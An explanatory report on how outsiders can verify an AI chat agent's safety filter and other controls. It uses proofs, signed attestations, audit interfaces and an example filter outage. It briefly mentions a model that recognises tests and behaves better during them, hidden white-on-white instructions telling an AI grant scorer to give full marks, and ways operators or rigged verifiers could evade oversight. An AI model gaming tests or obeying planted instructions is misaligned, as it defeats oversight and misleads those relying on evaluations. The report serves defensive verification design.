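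*I know a message m, a random value r and a program F such that hash(r, m) matches the receipt, hash(F) matches the published hash of filter 4.2, and F(m) = pass.*

An outsider who checked this proof would know that filter 4.2 passes that message, without seeing the message or the filter's rules. This is feasible with current methods. A personal-data filter is probably much smaller than Maverick, although somebody would first have to convert its rules into a circuit. FlashProve would need changes, because it protects only the weights in zero knowledge and is designed for a verifier who is also the user and so already has the prompt and the reply.

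The operator could also prove to an insurer, for example, that at least 99.9 per cent of the messages on a committed list have a filter decision. The proof need not reveal the exact percentage, which customers the messages went to or how many the filter flagged.

Neither proof would reveal September's outage, because both cover only receipts, and the 400 messages that skipped the filter have none. But if the chat platform cryptographically committed to its own list of deliveries, an operator with a complete log could prove that the log matches the list without publishing either.

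A proof also doesn't show when the filter ran. If the operator discovered the 400 messages in October, it could run filter 4.2 on them then, and the proofs would still be valid. Only a dated record that somebody else holds, or a platform that refuses messages without a receipt, can establish that the filter ran before delivery.

### Are proofs worth the cost?

Proving a reply takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, so no large provider is going to prove every reply. Proving every reply from a single agent may be affordable, however. If each of the two million September messages needed a full 1,024-token request, FlashProve would take about 5,200 GPU hours, or seven H100s running all month. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour, that is about $15,500. The proofs would fill 38 terabytes, and an auditor with a 24-thread computer would need more than a year to check them one after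 another. Checking 24 at a time, with one thread each, would take about three weeks if the computer had enough memory.

The computation needed for proofs is also falling. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois said at *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that researchers had been closing the gap between proving and inference over the previous two years. The workshop's summary describes real-time proofs for the most advanced models as increasingly plausible in the coming years. For now, trusted chips provide similar evidence with much less computation, but outsiders must trust the manufacturer and whoever guards the machine. Proofs make most sense for disputed replies, small filters and random samples.

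### False inputs and unsafe models

A proof shows that a program processed its input correctly, but not that the input was genuine. If the operator committed to "Your order has shipped" instead of the message a customer received, filter 4.2 would pass the harmless text and the proof would be valid. The retailer can detect this in its own chats by hashing its copy of each message with r and comparing the result with the commitment. An insurer has no copies, so it needs the retailer or the chat platform to confirm that the commitments match what customers received.

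The committed model may also be dangerous. A proof that certain weights produced a reply is valid even if the reply explains how to make a weapon. The commitment helps only if somebody has examined the same weights. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed how a developer can use zkSNARKs to prove that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on a test. If that proof and a later proof about a reply refer to the same commitment, a customer knows that the tested model produced the reply.

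The score is still only as informative as the test. Scaramuzza and colleagues compare the risk to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars' software behaved differently during official tests. Proofs can stop a developer from swapping the model after the test, but they can't stop a model from recognising a test and behaving better during it, because the same weights would run both times and both proofs would be correct.

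### Who can judge the proof system?

An insurer can run FlashProve's verifier to see whether it accepts a proof, but almost no insurer can tell whether the verifier is trustworthy. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* that the protocol paper is 114 pages long and that Anthropic's model Claude did much of the writing, programming and checking. A single mistake could let a provider prove a false claim.

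Anthropic's team wrote the protocol's completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge properties as theorems in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. According to 杨, Lean files make up 95.2 per cent of the published code, at nearly 400 MB. Lean checks each step, so nobody has to read all of that. A reviewer still has to read the theorems, to confirm that they express the right properties, and the assumptions behind them. 杨 notes that the system's security depends on a hash function called BLAKE2.

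Pogorelec describes two verifiers. One is written in Lean and runs slowly, and the team has proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The other is a faster C++ program for everyday use, which gave the same result as the Lean verifier on every test proof. The two could still differ on a proof that an attacker has designed to fool the C++ verifier, so the parties to an important dispute should use the Lean one.

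Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code may not match exactly, and the program that creates the proofs (the prover) has not been formally verified. If the verifier is sound, a faulty prover can't lead outsiders to accept a false statement, but it could leak information about the weights. The operator therefore has the most to lose from a faulty prover and is also in the best position to inspect its code.

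In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Rahul Dalal used Claude and Lean to check the main theorems of VEIL, a proof system that relies on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments. Dalal found strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but doesn't consider the check a suitable substitute for thorough peer review. An insurer, a regulator and a group of buyers could pay jointly for such a review, since they would all rely on the same verifier. They would need another review whenever the theorems or the verifier changed, but not for each new proof.

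## Designing a verification interface for all five parties

An operator that deals with each party separately may send an auditor a log, an insurer a form and a buyer a certificate, and nobody outside can tell whether the three agree. The operator can avoid this by issuing one signed attestation for each control and period, drawn from records that every party can query in more detail. The attestation has to make sense on its own, because most people who rely on it will never ask the operator anything.

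### The fields of an attestation

Software companies already exchange records of this kind. SLSA's *Verification summary*, part of a security standard for building and distributing software, defines a signed record of who verified a program, when, against which policy and with what result. Customers can rely on the verifier's conclusion while the producer keeps its build process confidential. A finished program doesn't change, but a filter can stop for nine minutes, so a claim about a filter needs to include a period and a coverage figure. SLSA's format has no fields for these, or for expiry or withdrawal.

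For the chat agent in September, a full attestation could look like this:

| Field | Entry (issued 5 October 2026) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Filter 4.2 checked 99.98 per cent of the messages that the chat agent sent to customers, before delivery. No message that it flagged in those checks reached a customer. This claim does not cover how well the filter recognises personal data. |
| System | The agent's live servers, all running the filter program whose hash the operator published in August |
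| Period | 1 September, 00:00, to 30 September, 24:00 (UTC) |
| Coverage | 1,999,600 of 2,000,000 messages. The total comes from the chat platform's list of deliveries. It includes messages that the agent resent after an error, but not email summaries. A blocked message counts once, because the customer received a standard apology in its place. |
| Method | Matching deliveries with signed filter receipts, in both directions, and comparing the servers' hardware attestation reports with the published hash |
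| Checked by | Audit firm A, which the operator chose and pays. The chat platform, a separate company, supplied the list. |
| Withheld | Message texts (customers' privacy), the filter's rules (they would help people evade it) and business customers' names (contracts). Audit firm A read the rules and one message. |
| Known exceptions | The filter was down from 16:20 to 16:29 on 14 September, and 400 messages skipped it. The operator ran the filter on them on 2 October, and it flagged one. Separately, the filter passed a message containing a stranger's address at 11:42 on 14 September. |
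| Expires | 29 December 2026, as evidence of current practice. The record of September does not expire. |
| Void if | For current practice: the operator changes the filter or its rules, or adds a new route to customers. Entirely: someone finds a delivery missing from the list, or steals a key that signed the evidence. |
| Status | Public withdrawal list, entry 212. This version replaces the one of 1 October, which the operator withdrew on 2 October. |

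The claim ends with a limit because readers tend to infer more than the evidence supports. *KNOX* (2026), a hardware-based system for supervising AI models, gives each attestation an "assertion" that defines what a verifier may conclude if the signature is valid.

Empty fields can also mislead. In SLSA's format, an empty list of dependencies means a program has none, while a missing list means the verifier makes no claim about them. The exceptions field should likewise read "none found" only if somebody looked, and "not checked" if nobody did.

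The address that the filter passed at 11:42 doesn't contradict the claim, since the filter did check that message. It should still be listed as an exception, because a buyer who learned of it elsewhere would reasonably wonder what else had been left out.

### Expiry and withdrawal

The operator issued its first attestation on 1 October, claiming on the basis of its own log alone that the filter had checked every message. The chat platform's delivery list arrived the next day and showed 400 more messages than the log. By then an insurer might have saved the first version in a file and a buyer might have attached it to a contract. A correction on the operator's website would not reach either of them.

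A withdrawal list solves part of this problem. It works best as a tamper-evident log that the operator and the audit firm can both add to but neither can delete from. Relying parties should download the whole list instead of looking up one entry, because a lookup would reveal to the operator who was about to make a decision. The operator should also record who received each attestation directly and notify them if it is withdrawn, since few people recheck a document they have already approved.

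Alternatively, attestations can expire quickly. If the operator's daily signed counts are each valid for two days, a buyer's software will soon detect when they stop. This doesn't suit attestations based on an audit firm's interviews, which the firm can't repeat every day.

Hardware evidence can become invalid without the operator doing anything. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes certificates that a trusted execution environment (TEE) issues once and outsiders can reuse. If someone breaks that version of the hardware, the chip maker revokes it, every certificate issued on it fails, and the operator has to repeat the work on a repaired machine. The chat agent's operator could match receipts to deliveries again years later if it kept the hashes, but it could not repeat a test of the filter on September's messages after deleting those messages.

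### What each party may ask

| Party | May ask for | How fresh | Protected content it may see | Suitable methods | If a check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Full lists, random samples and direct queries | At the end of the period | The filter's rules and sampled messages, on site | Log matching, disguised tests, interviews | Reports the exception or refuses to sign |
| Regulator | Counts first, then records, then originals | Days, or at once if it suspects deception | Whatever the law allows and the case requires | Signed records, documents, interviews | Orders the operator to keep evidence, and investigates |
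| Insurer | Whether coverage passed a threshold, and the times of outages | Monthly, and to the minute after a loss | None | Audited counts, zero-knowledge proofs of a threshold | Asks for a repair, or changes the terms |
| Procurement team | Coverage of its own customers' messages | Daily or monthly | Its own customers' chats | Inclusion proofs, matching with its own records | Uses its contract rights, and warns those affected |
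| Incident responder | Everything about one chat | Minutes | That chat, in full | Log search, replay | Switches off the faulty part, and suspends deletion |

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which shows OpenAI's staff only an alert's category and severity. The business customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content with OpenAI, for instance to appeal.

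Different views are safe only if they come from the same records. Shiina and colleagues warn that a provider could run two logs that both pass hardware attestation, write events to one, and show users the other. In their design, each log has its own public key, and a user checks that the AI service writes to the log with that key. All five parties could compare the key of the chat agent's log in the same way.

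### How the five parties deal with the missing receipts

On 16 September, two weeks before anyone knows about the gap, the retailer passes on a shopper's complaint about seeing a stranger's address. The responder enters the chat's number and within a minute gets a receipt showing that filter 4.2 passed the message on 14 September at 11:42:08. So the filter ran but failed to recognise the address. The responder opens the chat, finds an address format that the rules don't cover, and blocks the agent's access to addresses until the engineers have added the format. The responder doesn't discover the outage later on 14 September, because the search covered only one message.

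On 2 October, the auditor compares the chat platform's list with the receipts and finds 400 deliveries without a receipt, all within nine minutes. Either the filter didn't run, or it ran and somebody lost the records. The servers' logs show that the filter program stopped at 16:20 and restarted at 16:29, so the filter didn't run. The auditor refuses to support the claim of "every message" and asks why nobody noticed.

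The operator withdraws its first attestation and suspends deletion of the 400 messages, which was due to begin on 14 October. It then runs filter 4.2 on them while the auditor watches. On 1 September the filter flagged 37 of about 67,000 messages, and at that rate it has about a one-in-five chance of flagging any of the 400. It flags one, in which the agent gave a shopper somebody else's phone number.

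That message and nine others went to customers of the retailer. The operator tells the retailer the same day, and the retailer's procurement team checks the number by comparing the receipts for its 50,000 messages with its own chats. It also finds ten missing. The retailer now has 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority, and it warns the person whose number leaked. Under their contract, the gap counts as a fault to repair because the operator reported it within three days of finding it. The retailer asks for nightly matching, which would have exposed the gap on 15 September.

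The regulator already has the counts from the new attestation, so it asks when the operator could have known its claim was false. The records show that an alarm went off at 16:21 on 14 September and that nobody opened it. The operator therefore had the information it needed when it signed the false claim on 1 October. The regulator interviews the manager who signed, to find out whether they knew. It reads the flagged message but doesn't need the other 399.

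The insurer had asked only whether coverage was above 99.9 per cent, and the answer is yes in both versions. It sees no messages and does not change the premium. It insures 80 clients that use the same filter, so it checks whether their filters stopped at the same time. None did, which suggests a fault at this operator rather than in the filter. The insurer asks the operator to fix its alarms before renewal.

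### Twenty questions

Suppose the interface answers any yes-or-no question about September's messages, and a dishonest employee of one of the five parties wants to find the message with the phone number. Even a harmless-sounding question such as "Was it sent before 15 September?" can halve the number of candidates. If each question is chosen to halve the remaining candidates, 20 answers can single out one message among about a million (2^20 is 1,048,576), and 21 can single out one among two million.

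The same method can extract a message's contents. Seventeen answers are enough to identify one card number among the 100,000 that fit a known beginning and ending.

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a way to limit this kind of extraction. An AI auditor inside a TEE reads a company's private files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions caps the leak at 80 bits. That is too little to reveal a 256-bit cryptographic key but enough to reveal a 16-digit card number, which contains only about 53 bits. The limit therefore has to be low enough to protect the smallest secret in the data. It should also apply to all outsiders together, because five parties with ten questions each could pool their answers.

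An operator can reduce leakage in at least four ways, and each makes the interface less useful to somebody.

Using a fixed list of questions doesn't make the answers less accurate, because the operator can check every question and every combination of questions before anyone asks. But the list can't cover a problem that nobody foresaw, so it suits insurers much better than responders.

**A limit on queries** also leaves each answer exact. After ten well-chosen questions, about 2,000 of the two million messages would still be candidates. The limit may also keep an honest auditor from following up on an odd answer.

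**A minimum group size** stops questions about one person. The operator should apply it to the number of messages a question covers, so that anyone can ask how many of September's two million messages went unchecked. If the interface instead hid every figure below 1,000, it would hide the 400 unchecked messages. Even with the minimum applied correctly, subtracting one total from another can expose a single customer. A shop with 300 messages also gets no figure unless the operator exempts customers' questions about their own data.

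**Added noise** makes that subtraction unreliable. Under differential privacy, the usual method, the interface adds a random amount to each answer so that no single message can change the odds of any answer by more than a factor of e^ε. For a count, the noise stays within about 3/ε of zero 95 per cent of the time. With ε = 0.1, that is 30 either way, so the 400 might appear as anything from 370 to 430. Coverage still rounds to 99.98 per cent. But if 20 questions share that total ε of 0.1, each gets 0.005 and the noise grows to 600 either way, more than the gap.

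Noise also makes it impossible to confirm a claim about "every message", because a true count of zero looks much the same as a true count of ten. A dishonest operator could blame the noise for a false figure, so a program that outsiders have inspected should add the noise.

For the chat agent, a fixed list of questions would be enough for the insurer and most buyers. The auditor could work on site, ask its own questions up to a limit, and take away only agreed results. The responder needs one exact record, which adding noise or grouping records would obscure, so the interface has to protect records by restricting who can search and logging each search.

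### Releasing only what both sides agreed

An outsider could ask unforeseen questions more safely if the two sides had already agreed on the form of the answer. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes this for rival countries that want to check each other's AI data centres. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The proposal is a working draft, and parts of it still need testing. It works as follows:

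1. Devices on the data centre's network cables hash the traffic. Only the hashes go to the verifier, and the owner keeps the data.
2. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The owner loads the matching data into isolated computers in its own building.
3. At least three sets of computers check the data separately. Each side trusts one of them, and a third party trusts another. They rerun the AI's work and apply the agreed rules.
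4. If the results agree, both sides receive the same answer in the agreed format. If nothing is wrong, the answer can consist of just the hashes that the verifier picked.

Because the verifier sees only hashes, it can't aim a question at a particular customer. It can also choose its questions after the event, so a cheater would have to guess what software might look for years later. But asking later depends on the owner keeping the data, which is hard to reconcile with deleting customers' chats after 30 days.

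Even failures can leak information. A verifier's computer could be rigged to give a wrong result, and the disagreement would block the answer. Whether an answer arrives is one bit of information, so the rigged computer could slowly send out a secret through a series of deliberate faults. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate.

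Three sets of computers would be excessive for a customer-service agent, but the operator can still decide in advance what the output will contain. The auditor's matching program could return only the number of deliveries, the number of receipts, the mismatches in each direction, and the start and end of any gap. To learn more, the auditor would need to take a further step that both sides had agreed on, such as reading a flagged message.

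### A design for grant applications

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out a complete design for a different setting, in which a public agency uses an AI model to help score research grant applications. The agency keeps the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't write to please the model. A rejected applicant wants to know that the agency used the approved model and rules to score the actual proposal.

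The system first hashes the original file. It then removes hidden content, such as instructions to give full marks written in white on a white background. It records anything suspicious in a report and hashes the cleaned version. A TEE loads the model, the scoring rules and the prompt, scores the cleaned text, and signs a bundle containing the hashes, the chip's report, the time and the scores. A human panel makes the final decision.

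Anyone with the bundle can check that the chip's signature is genuine and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. They can compare the chip's report with a manifest, a list of approved hashes that the agency signed and put in a public log when it adopted the policy. They can also compare the first hash with the file the applicant submitted and confirm that an independent timestamp predates the dispute.

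| Field | In the grant bundle? |
|---|---|
| Claim | Implied. The paper states it precisely, but the bundle doesn't |
| System | Yes, in detail: model, rules, prompt and software |
| Period | Yes, the time of the evaluation |
| Coverage | No |
| Method | Yes, through the chip's report and the hashes |
| Checked by | No, although the design calls for an independent verifier |
| Withheld | No, although the paper explains the reasons |
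| Known exceptions | Partly, in the report on suspicious content |
| Expires | No |
| Void if | No |
| Status | No |

Some of these omissions are harmless. A score for one proposal on one day doesn't go out of date, so the bundle hardly needs an expiry date. Being able to withdraw a bundle is more important, because somebody may later discover that the cleaning software deleted a page from every proposal in a certain format. Applicants would then need a way to find out that their bundles were no longer good evidence.

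The missing coverage field is the most serious weakness. Each bundle covers one evaluation, so an agency could score a disliked proposal three times, keep the lowest result and present a valid bundle. A counter of evaluations inside the TEE would help. If the agency published the total and it exceeded the number of proposals, somebody could ask the agency to explain the difference.

The cleaning also takes place outside the TEE. Two hashes can't show whether the agency removed a hidden instruction or a paragraph of good results, so an auditor has to repeat the cleaning on the original file and compare the outcome. Bicakci's text includes the report on suspicious content in the bundle but omits it from the formula for what the TEE signs. An implementer should add the report to that formula, because otherwise the agency could edit it later.

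The bundle also includes the model's written reasons for its scores. A single applicant would learn little from them, but a consultant who collected 200 bundles could probably work out many of the secret scoring rules. Bicakci accepts that applicants may infer something from many results and suggests differential privacy for published statistics.

Bicakci says the design doesn't show whether a score is fair or scientifically sound. Bicakci also acknowledges that the agency has a conflict of interest, because it both runs the system and defines the approved configuration, and would prefer an independent body to keep the manifest.

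### Who writes the questions, runs the verifier and pays

An operator that writes its own questions can choose ones it will pass. Imamura's system runs automated checks on secret source code inside a TEE and publishes the settings and results, but the developer can similarly run many checks and show only the favorable results. Imamura therefore recommends that relying parties specify the checks they require. For the chat agent, a group of buyers, insurers and auditors could write the standard list of questions. The operator could object that an answer would reveal protected content, but would have to propose another question that settled the same point. The attestation should list any question the operator still refused to answer.

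The questions also need definite answers. Rowstron tested the AI auditor on 21 published programs, first with the paper that described each program and then with the wrong paper. With the wrong papers, the auditor correctly answered "no" every time it was asked whether the program matched the paper and whether it had produced the paper's results. Three other questions concerned only the program, such as whether it was good enough for commercial use. The programs were the same in both rounds, yet 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed. Answers to "Is the filter well designed?" would probably be just as unstable, whereas "How many deliveries have no receipt?" has one right answer.

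The verifier should run somewhere neither side controls. A developer could tamper with its own hardware, and Imamura adds that a dishonest host could steal the developer's code. A large cloud company with no stake in the result is a reasonable choice. If people have to do the checking, Brundage and colleagues suggest background checks and dividing the most sensitive material among several auditors. For example, one auditor could read the filter's rules while another handled the messages. Whoever combined their findings might miss a problem that only someone who had seen both would notice.

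The operator will usually have to pay for verification, because outsiders can read a published attestation without contributing. An operator with 3,000 business customers could recover a $90,000 annual bill by adding $30 a year to each contract. However, an operator that chooses its own verifier might replace one that reports bad news. To prevent this, the buyers and insurers could choose the verifier for a fixed term of perhaps three years, with the operator paying the whole fee in advance. Responders should never have to pay for each query, since that would discourage them from searching during an emergency.

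### Why "cannot be verified" must be an allowed answer

SLSA's format allows only PASSED or FAILED. If a disk failure destroyed the filter's receipts for 20 September, the auditor would have to either say that the filter ran that day or accuse the operator of not running it, without evidence for either. Under commercial pressure, many auditors would choose PASSED.

Other designs allow more answers. The IETF draft standard *Attestation Results* (2026) has four tiers for each claim: affirming, warning, contraindicated and none. Rowstron's AI auditor can answer "unsure", or "error" if something went wrong with the check.

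An operator could destroy damaging evidence so that a failure is recorded as "cannot be verified". Cankaya's design addresses this by separating three outcomes. If the owner can't produce data that matches an earlier commitment, it has failed verification. If rerunning the work gives a different result, the two sides investigate, because the cause could be a false statement or a technical fault. If the verifying computers produce different results from each other, nothing leaves the building and the two sides also investigate.

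The chat agent's operator could adopt a similar rule. If it had promised to keep receipts for a year and lost a day of them, it would have broken that promise even if the filter had worked. The attestation would record 20 September as "cannot be verified: receipts lost" and count that day's messages, about 67,000, in the total but not among those checked. Verified coverage for the month would fall to about 96.6 per cent. An insurer that required 99.9 per cent could ask for other evidence or decline to rely on the claim, without anyone having to prove that the filter was off.
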